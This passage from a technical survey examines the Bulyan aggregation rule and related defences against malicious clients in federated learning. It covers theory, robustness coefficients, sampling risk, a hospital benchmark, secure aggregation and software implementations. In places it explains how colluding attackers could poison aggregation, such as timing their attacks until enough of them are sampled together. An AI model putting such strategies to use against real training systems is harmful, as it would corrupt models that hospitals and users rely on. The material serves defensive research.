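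Later methods build on the same idea. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance when new gradients get little weight. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies a robust rule to clients' momenta in Muon, an optimiser for parameters arranged in matrices.

### Noise added for privacy

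Some federations use differential privacy, a formal guarantee that a model reveals little about any one record. Clients usually cap the length of their gradients and add random noise to every coordinate. As the model grows, the cap stays fixed but the length of the noise vector grows with √d. With a million parameters, a cap of 1 and noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the noise vector has a length of 10. The variance condition for Bulyan with 39 clients and f = 9 would allow at most 0.055. Even with momentum at μ = 0.99, the remaining noise would be about 13 times that limit.

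A rule can work without meeting the condition, so this does not prove that training fails. However, *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) describes the condition as the only theoretical test of resilience available at the time.

### Why rules without memory can fail

Momentum also gives the server information about earlier rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a server needs such information to reach the best model.

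Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter, each using one example per round. A tenth of all examples give a gradient of 3 and the rest give 0, so the true gradient is 0.3. If every client is honest, about ten of them send 3 in each round. Now suppose every honest client always sends 0, but 20 clients are Byzantine and about ten of those send 3 in each round. The true gradient is now 0, but the server still receives about ten 3s and the rest 0s. A rule that uses only the current round cannot distinguish the two cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

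The difference becomes obvious over 100 rounds. If every client is honest, each one's average is close to 0.3, but if there are attackers, 80 clients average 0 and the other 20 average about 1.5. Client momentum works because each update includes some of this history.

The theorem covers any method whose result stays the same when the clients' names are shuffled in every round. For each such method, there is a training problem with a single minimum on which the expected loss stays at least a fixed amount above the minimum, however long training lasts. This amount is proportional to the share of Byzantine clients and to the variance of honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues list Bulyan among the affected rules, along with Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean. They describe the result as divergence, but the theorem shows only that some error remains on a worst-case problem. It is compatible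 with the earlier convergence proofs because the variance condition those proofs require fails near the minimum.

They also prove that training with client momentum does converge if the rule's squared error is at most a constant times the Byzantine share δ times the squared spread of honest updates. Over T rounds, the average squared gradient is then of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

Adding clients shrinks the 1/n term but not δ. The proof assumes that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. If attackers could take over different clients in each round, history would not help and no method could converge. A phone that trains only once also has no history to average.

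In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean, especially against *A Little Is Enough* and the attack from *Fall of Empires*. The tests did not include Bulyan.

### Measuring robustness with one coefficient

(α, f)-Byzantine resilience depends on the true gradient and on how noisy honest updates are. A newer definition, from *Fixing by Mixing*, needs neither. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

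‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i in S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The set S stands for the honest clients. Since the server does not know who they are, the inequality must hold for every possible S. In words, the squared error of the aggregate is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. A definition from 2022 had used the largest distance between two honest updates, which a single honest outlier can inflate.

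The coefficient carries over directly to training. If clients send exact gradients of their own data and the server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule for T rounds, it finds a model where

‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (initial cost − lowest possible cost)/T

Here L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and G² is a limit on how much honest clients' gradients differ because their data differ. Running more rounds shrinks the last term but not 4κG². No method can reduce the remaining error below the order of (f/n) · G², because attackers can pose as honest clients with unusual data.

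κ also implies a milder variance condition than the original proofs. If the data are i.i.d., the honest average is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, so the expected aggregate lies within √κ typical honest errors of it. For Krum with 39 clients and f = 9, *Fixing by Mixing* gives κ = 8.6, so the gradient needs to be only about 2.9 times as long as the typical error, not 18.3 times. This applies to the variant of Krum with one more neighbour in each score. Much of the strictness of the original condition therefore came from the proof.

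Bulyan appears to have no published coefficient. *Fixing by Mixing* covers Krum, the two medians and the trimmed mean. Bareilles and colleagues classify Bulyan as a "meta-aggregation" rule, one that works on top of another rule, and do not analyse it.

For 39 clients, f = 9 and the revised number of passes, Bulyan's best possible coefficient κ is roughly between 1.7 and 30, which is too wide a range to compare it with Krum. The upper limit holds because Bulyan returns the median of the selection set in this case, and that median lies within the honest range in every coordinate. Its squared error in each coordinate is therefore at most the sum of the 30 honest squared deviations, so κ = 30 is always enough. For the lower limit, suppose that 20 clients send 1 and 19 send 0. Bulyan selects ten 1s and nine 0s and returns 1. If nine of the clients sending 1 are Byzantine, the honest average is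 0.37 and the squared error is 1.7 times the honest variance.

The coefficient also doesn't measure how much of an error falls on one parameter, which Bulyan was designed to limit. Like Krum's distances, it reflects only the error's total length.

### Multi-Krum and the optimal coefficient

If a rule is (f, κ)-robust for one value of κ, it is also robust for every larger value, so a published κ may be far too high. Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest value that works. They bound it for Multi-Krum, computed from a single set of scores, when the server averages m updates:

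κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min{ (√2 + 1)², ( (√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√m + f/m )² }

With 39 clients and f = 9, this is 8.3 for Krum and stays at 8.3 until m reaches 21, then falls to 5.2 at m = 30. If attackers are a tiny share of the clients, the improvement begins when m is about 17% of n.

The table compares upper bounds from both papers, leaving out Bulyan.

| Rule | 39 clients, f = 9 | 100 clients, f = 9 |
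|---|---|---|
| Lowest κ possible for any rule | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Krum | 8.3 | 6.5 |

These figures do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum, because in the smaller federation Multi-Krum's κ* could be as high as 5.2 and Krum's as low as 1.7. One of the paper's examples favours Krum. Nine clients send −1, 21 send 0 and nine send 0.99. Multi-Krum with m = 30 drops the −1s because they are slightly farther from the 0s. If the clients sending 0.99 are the attackers, the honest average is −0.3, but the server returns about 0.3. Krum, the median and Bulyan would all return 0.

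Bareilles and colleagues call their 2026 proof that Multi-Krum is robust the first, although the earlier Multi-Bulyan paper, by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, also offered one. El-Mhamdi is an author of both papers, which prove different properties. The Multi-Bulyan paper argues for (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which concerns the expected output when honest gradients are i.i.d. and the variance condition holds. The result from Bareilles and colleagues holds for any set of vectors, however unequal the clients' data.

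The new proof also avoids the gap in the old one, which relied on the assumption that all m selected updates score as well as an honest client's. Bareilles and colleagues use only the average of the m lowest scores, which cannot exceed the average score of the honest clients. Since a finite κ implies (α, f)-resilience when the noise is small enough, their argument also supports the earlier conclusion, at least for the variant of Krum they study.

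### Honest clients with unusual data

Momentum reduces random noise but not lasting differences between clients. For example, averaging over time makes a hospital with unusual patients stand out more, so a rule that favours central updates will keep discarding that hospital's updates.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed how much harm unequal data can do even without attackers. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients, making each digit rarer than the one before. They also designed a "mimic" attack, in which five of 25 clients copy one honest client, which makes its data seem more typical than they are. No filter can detect the copies, because they are valid honest updates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

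| Rule | No attack, equal data | No attack, unequal data | Mimic attack, equal data | Mimic attack, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |

With unequal data and no attackers, the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

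If half the clients send 1 and half send −1, the average is about 0, but Krum and the median return 1 or −1. *Learning from History* makes the same claim about Bulyan, though this holds only when Bulyan averages few values. With 101 clients, f = 9 and a split of 51 to 50, Bulyan averages 63 values per coordinate and returns about 0.3. A federation with many more clients than Bulyan's minimum is therefore less affected by this problem.

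### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing makes updates more alike before the server compares them. The server shuffles the clients, divides them into buckets of s clients, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging cuts the variance between honest buckets by a factor of s. But one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can rise by the same factor. Pairing 39 clients gives 20 buckets, and Bulyan could then tolerate four attackers instead of nine.

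*Fixing by Mixing* proposes replacing random buckets with nearest-neighbour mixing, because the buckets can turn out badly in any given round. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, then applies a robust rule to the n mixtures. With 39 clients and f = 9, each mixture averages 30 updates, and even the most unusual client contributes a thirtieth of its own mixture.

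If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

With 1,000 clients and f = 9, mixing lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 0.5. Once f exceeds about a tenth of the clients, however, the formula gives Krum a higher bound with mixing than without it. For the trimmed mean, the formula never gives a lower bound with mixing than without it.

In experiments, mixing helped more than this theory predicts. *Fixing by Mixing* trained models on very unequal MNIST data with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, under five attacks. The table gives each method's accuracy (%) under the attack that hurt it most. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

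| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Every run used client momentum with μ = 0.9, so the low figures for the rules alone suggest that momentum is not enough when data are this unequal. Bulyan's guarantee would not have held in these runs, because it needs 19 clients to tolerate four attackers.

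With mixing followed by a trimmed mean, as with Bulyan, the server measures the distance between every pair of updates, uses those distances to decide which updates to combine, and then removes extreme values in each coordinate. Both take O(n²d) time, but mixing needs no repeated passes and only 2f + 1 clients.

The main difference is that Bulyan removes extreme values before it averages, while mixing averages first. Suppose nine of 39 clients use the 2018 attack on the model with 10,000 parameters, without momentum. If they add slightly less than 10 to one coordinate, their updates are closer to each honest update than the other honest updates are. All nine enter every mixture, and each mixture contains 9/30 of the error. The trimmed mean cannot remove an error that all its inputs share, so the aggregate is off by about 3 in that coordinate, or 30 standard deviations. Bulyan's aggregate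 would be off by at most about 1.5 standard deviations.

Mixing does better than Bulyan when error is measured by total length. Against Bulyan, a careful attacker might cause an error of 1.5 standard deviations in all 10,000 parameters, which has a length of 15. Against mixing, the same nine clients could also spread their shift over every parameter, but the error would have a length of only about 3.

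## Bulyan in large and small federations

A federation of phones draws a new sample of clients each round, so the number of attackers in it varies by chance. A federation of hospitals keeps the same members throughout but often has too few for Bulyan. Either kind may also hide clients' individual updates from the server, which Bulyan needs to compare.

### Sampling from a large population

Bulyan's limit of f attackers applies to every sample separately, not to the whole population. If a share p of a very large population is malicious, the chance that a sample of n contains more than f malicious clients is

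P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k = f + 1, …, n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of n.

Suppose that 10% of phones are malicious and the server samples 39 phones each round with f = 9. An average sample contains 3.9 malicious phones, but about 0.42% of samples contain ten or more, which is more than f allows. A run of 1,000 rounds has a 98% chance of including at least one such sample, and Google's Japanese keyboard model took 3,000 rounds to train.

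A larger sample lowers the risk because its malicious share varies less. It also increases the server's computation, which grows as O(n²d). The table assumes that 10% of the population is malicious and uses the highest f that Bulyan allows for each sample size.

| Phones sampled | f | Chance of exceeding f in a round | Expected number of such rounds in 3,000 | Distances per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
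| 39 | 9 | 0.42% | 12 | 741 |
| 59 | 14 | 0.055% | 1.6 | 1,711 |
| 79 | 19 | 0.0076% | 0.2 | 3,081 |
| 99 | 24 | 0.0011% | 0.03 | 4,851 |

When 10% of phones are malicious, sampling 99 phones instead of 39 makes rounds with too many attackers for Bulyan almost 400 times rarer, but requires computing 6.5 times as many distances. The gain is much smaller if attackers are more common. When 20% of phones are malicious, attackers exceed Bulyan's limit in 24% of rounds with 39 phones and 12% with 99. Near 25%, larger samples stop helping, because Bulyan requires attackers to make up less than a quarter of the sample. A plain median over 39 phones tolerates 19 attackers, and at a 10% malicious share a sample would exceed that about once in ten billion rounds.

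Bulyan can fail in a round that has just one attacker more than f. With 39 clients, f = 9 and the revised number of passes, the selection set has 19 members. Ten attackers using the 2018 attack can take the first ten places if their shift is just under √d · σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest updates in one coordinate. They then form a majority of the set, so the median in the poisoned coordinate is one of their values. In the example with 10,000 parameters, Bulyan's output in that coordinate would be wrong by 100 standard deviations, as would Krum's. The published version selects 21 updates and would fail in this way only with 11 attackers, a number that occurs in about 0.1% of rounds.

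It is unclear how much harm a few such rounds would do, because El Mhamdi and colleagues kept up their attack for at least 50 consecutive rounds. Attackers who can communicate could behave honestly until enough of them are sampled in the same round. They can also improve their odds by always replying, because honest phones sometimes lose their connection. If one of 39 phones drops out, the 38 remaining updates allow an f of only 8.

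Experiments can hide this risk by fixing the number of attackers in each round, as Tijani and colleagues did in their tests of LiBRA. If they had drawn samples of 12 clients at random from the same 100, about 62% of the samples would have contained more than the two attackers that Bulyan was set to tolerate.

### Four and six hospitals

Bulyan needs at least seven institutions to guard against one attacker. In November 2026, Malkani published a comparison of eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each divided by the institution that collected the data: heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer survival records from six regions and skin images from six centres. The rules were plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point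 before averaging them.

Malkani made each hospital the attacker in turn, then each pair of hospitals, mostly with 20 random seeds. Of the 84,344 results listed in the study, 54,214 are actual training runs, and the other 30,130 are combinations in which the rule needed more clients than the federation had. Bulyan could not run on any of the medical datasets, and Malkani advises never deploying it with six or fewer hospitals.

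Four hospitals are also too few for Krum and Multi-Krum. The trimmed mean with f = 1 is then the same as the median, because both average the middle two values. The rules that could run barely helped. With one attacker, mean accuracy on the heart data across attacks and attackers was 64.3% for plain averaging and between 64.1% and 65.0% for the median, geometric median and centred clipping.

Results were better with six hospitals. On the skin images, one attacker lowered plain averaging's score by 9.4 points and the robust rules' scores by 2.2 to 5.5. On the cancer data, plain averaging lost 8.8 points and the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. However, Krum did badly even without an attacker. On the cancer data, it chose the update from Canada, the smallest region, which had 40 training patients, in nearly three quarters of rounds, and it scored 13 points below plain averaging.

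A seventh hospital would make Bulyan usable but not very attractive. With the revised number of passes, it would output the median of only three updates, while a plain median would use all seven and tolerate three attackers.

### When one hospital holds most of the data

The largest skin-image centre holds 53.4% of the training images. Federated systems often weight clients by how much data they hold, and Malkani tested the rules with and without such weights. A weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights reaches one half, so a client with more than half the weight always determines it. With no attacker, the weighted median returned the largest centre's update. The other five centres gained little or nothing by taking part, and would have lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving.

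Malkani also separated the harm done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. Each attacked run had a control run that excluded the attacker and trained the remaining hospitals on the same random batches. The table shows the results on the skin images when the largest centre attacked. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over classes so that rare conditions count as much as common ones, and changes are in percentage points.

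| Rule | No attack | Lost data | Attack damage | Weighted: no attack | Weighted: lost data | Weighted: attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 49.6 | −10.6 | −8.5 | 54.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 | 48.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | −9.1 | −2.3 | 48.8 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | −7.7 | −3.3 | 49.0 | −14.6 | −19.5 |
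| Centred clipping | 49.4 | −10.4 | −2.9 | 54.6 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
| Krum | 23.2 | −7.2 | +5.7 | – | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | −13.5 | +2.0 | 52.7 | −17.5 | −1.7 |

Without weights, the median lost 11.3 points, but two thirds of that came from losing the centre's images, which no aggregation rule can replace. With weights, the attacker controlled the median completely, and accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. The weighted trimmed mean and weighted Multi-Krum resisted the attack because they discard updates first and apply the weights only to what is left. Malkani's weighted Bulyan does the same, so it would probably avoid the median's failure in a federation large enough to run it.

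Accuracy averaged over all patients can also hide harm to a single hospital. In one attack on the heart data, the malicious hospital shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points under plain averaging and by 9.5 points under the median. Malkani used simple linear models throughout, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger networks, but the client counts that rule out Bulyan do not depend on the model.

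### Secure aggregation hides what Bulyan needs

A server that can read a client's update can sometimes reconstruct the client's private data from it. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In the usual method, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter, and one client adds it to its value while the other subtracts it.

Suppose that A, B and C hold 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and their shared numbers are 5 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. They send

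A: 0.8 + 5 − 3 = 2.8

B: 1.0 − 5 + 8 = 4.0

C: 1.2 + 3 − 8 = −3.8

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 3.0, and if they come from a wide enough range, the server cannot learn anything about the individual values from the separate messages. But this also hides malicious values. The server cannot measure the distance between two updates or find the median of a coordinate, so it cannot carry out either stage of Bulyan.

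Tijani and colleagues note that secure aggregation still works with rules that use only sums. These include plain averaging and the geometric median, which a server can compute as a series of averages. Most work on secure aggregation leaves malicious updates to other defences. For example, *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) adds protection against a server that tampers with the model but assumes that clients follow the protocol.

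One compromise is to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This is bucketing with the members' updates hidden, and it has the same weakness, because one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With 390 clients in groups of ten, Bulyan would receive 39 averages and tolerate nine bad ones. Nine attackers in different groups, only 2.3% of the clients, would be enough to reach that limit.

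### Computing distances and medians under encryption

Cryptography can also let servers compare updates without access to their contents. Under homomorphic encryption, a server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted result. Under secret sharing, each client splits its numbers into random-looking pieces, and several parties compute on the pieces and combine them only at the end. A squared distance needs only subtraction, multiplication and addition, which both methods can do directly. A median needs comparisons, which are much slower.

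Bulyan's repeated selection adds almost no cryptographic work, because once the servers have decrypted the distances, every selection pass is ordinary arithmetic on a table. The coordinate-wise stage must still compare individual values for every parameter.

*PRoVeFL* implements Krum and the trimmed mean, but not Bulyan, with two or more servers that can decrypt data only if they all cooperate. All clients multiply their updates by the same secret number r, then encrypt them. For Krum, the servers subtract the encrypted updates from one another, square the differences and decrypt the results. The factor r makes every squared difference r² times too large, but does not change the order of the Krum scores.

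For the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt the differences without squaring them, and the sign of each difference shows which value is larger. The servers sort the values with a fixed sequence of these comparisons, which takes on the order of n · log²n comparisons per parameter instead of one for every pair. The table gives the amount of data exchanged with two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters.

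| Clients | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 50 | 3.22 GB | 0.82 GB |
| 100 | 13.03 GB | 2.26 GB |
| 200 | 26.18 GB | 5.92 GB |

Unencrypted, 100 updates of this size would occupy 40 MB, so Krum exchanges more than 300 times as much data. The figure for 200 clients is surprisingly low, because doubling the number of clients quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the data exchanged. The paper does not explain this.

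Based on the same figures, Bulyan with 100 clients and f = 24 would need roughly 14 GB per training round to compute all the distances and then sort about 50 selected updates. Most of that is for the distances. The masking also leaks some information, since multiplying all the differences by the same factor hides their absolute sizes but not their relative sizes.

A single server can compute a trimmed mean without decrypting anything, but it takes longer. In *SABLE*, Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues (2023) chose a coordinate-wise rule because their encryption packs many numbers together and processes them all at once. Aggregating 15 updates of 79,510 parameters took 17.3 minutes on one processor core and 1.24 minutes on 16 cores. At the faster speed, aggregation alone would take about 21 hours over the 1,000 rounds of their handwriting experiment. To get these times, they rounded each value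 to two bits, which did not noticeably reduce accuracy on that task.

Secret sharing moves much of the work to the clients. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), clients compute the distances on shares of one another's updates, and the server reconstructs only the distances. With n clients and d parameters, sharing the updates so that cheating is exposed takes on the order of dn² communication per client. For 39 clients and a million parameters, that is about 1.5 billion numbers per client, ignoring constant factors, compared with the one million a client ordinarily sends. The protocol is for nearest-neighbour mixing, which needs only sums of the chosen updates once the distances are known, while Bulyan would also need a private median.

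*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes such a median without a server. Small committees of clients repeatedly count how many values lie below a trial number, and each count halves the range that can contain the median. A count is a sum, so this avoids sorting, but it still requires a great deal of communication. With 1,000 participants, a tenth of them malicious, the busiest participant exchanges 392 GB to find the median of a single parameter in ten steps, including the data exchanged to add noise for differential privacy. That would take 52 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

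### What the software runs

Flower, a widely used open-source library for federated learning, includes Bulyan. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan* (2025) shows that this implementation selects all n − 2f updates in a single call to its Multi-Krum function instead of repeating Krum. The coordinate-wise stage follows the published algorithm.

A single selection can choose different updates than repeated passes would. In the earlier example with 11 clients, it would keep I instead of E. The coordinate-wise stage would still discard P's poisoned −1.3, and the limit on each coordinate would still hold. Flower's version also avoids the published algorithm's counting problem, because Krum always scores the full set of clients. Users who want repeated passes can supply their own selection function.

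Flower's default setting is more of a concern because it sets f to 0, which makes Bulyan select every update and average every value. An operator who uses Bulyan without changing this default gets a plain unweighted average, which a single client can control. If f is above 0 and fewer than 4f + 3 clients reply, Flower logs a warning and skips aggregation for that round.

FedSecurity, a library of attacks and defences, does repeat the selection. FedSecurity's *bulyan_defense.py* measures all the distances once, then chooses and removes one update at a time until it has n − 2f. It departs from the published algorithm in three other ways:

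- It adds up distances where Krum adds up squared distances.
- It counts two more neighbours in each score.
- It averages n − 4f − 1 values per coordinate, one fewer than the published version.

The extra neighbours happen to stop identical attackers from getting a perfect score in the last pass, but they also invalidate Krum's proof. If all f attackers are present, every honest client's score now includes its distance to at least one attacker, so attackers can influence the honest scores.

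### Other procedures under the name Bulyan

Some papers use the name for a rule further from the original. The "Bulyan" in *Resilient Federated Chain* is actually single-pass Multi-Krum. It averages five updates and has no coordinate-wise stage, so a poisoned value in any of them enters the average unfiltered.

The table compares the versions for 39 clients and f = 9.

| Version | Selection | Updates selected | Values averaged per coordinate |
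|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan as published in 2018 | 21 passes | 21 | 3 |
| Bulyan with the revised count | 19 passes | 19 | 1 |
| Flower Labs | One Multi-Krum selection | 21 | 3 |
| FedSecurity | 21 passes | 21 | 2 |
| *Resilient Federated Chain* | One set of Krum scores | 5 | 5, with no trimming |

These differences can distort comparisons. With 75 clients per round and no attackers, *Resilient Federated Chain* reports a final accuracy of 80% to 81% on CIFAR-10 for its "Bulyan" and 97% for plain averaging. The gap does not show how much accuracy Bulyan itself loses, because the published rule, with f = 9, would average 39 values per coordinate instead of five. The paper's "geometric median" also differs from the standard rule of that name. It minimises the sum of squared distances, so two colluding attackers can defeat it.

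Mahdavi and colleagues overstate Bulyan's computing cost because they mistakenly treat it as running several robust rules in parallel. Their experiments do not include Bulyan, so the mistake does not affect their measurements.

Published results for "Bulyan" are comparable only if the papers report n, f, the number of updates selected and the coordinate-wise step, or release their code. Results from Flower's version are evidence about selection followed by trimming, but cannot show what repeated selection adds.

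No production deployment of Bulyan appears to be publicly documented. Flower makes the rule easy to switch on, but its source code does not show how many operators use it or whether they change the default value of f.
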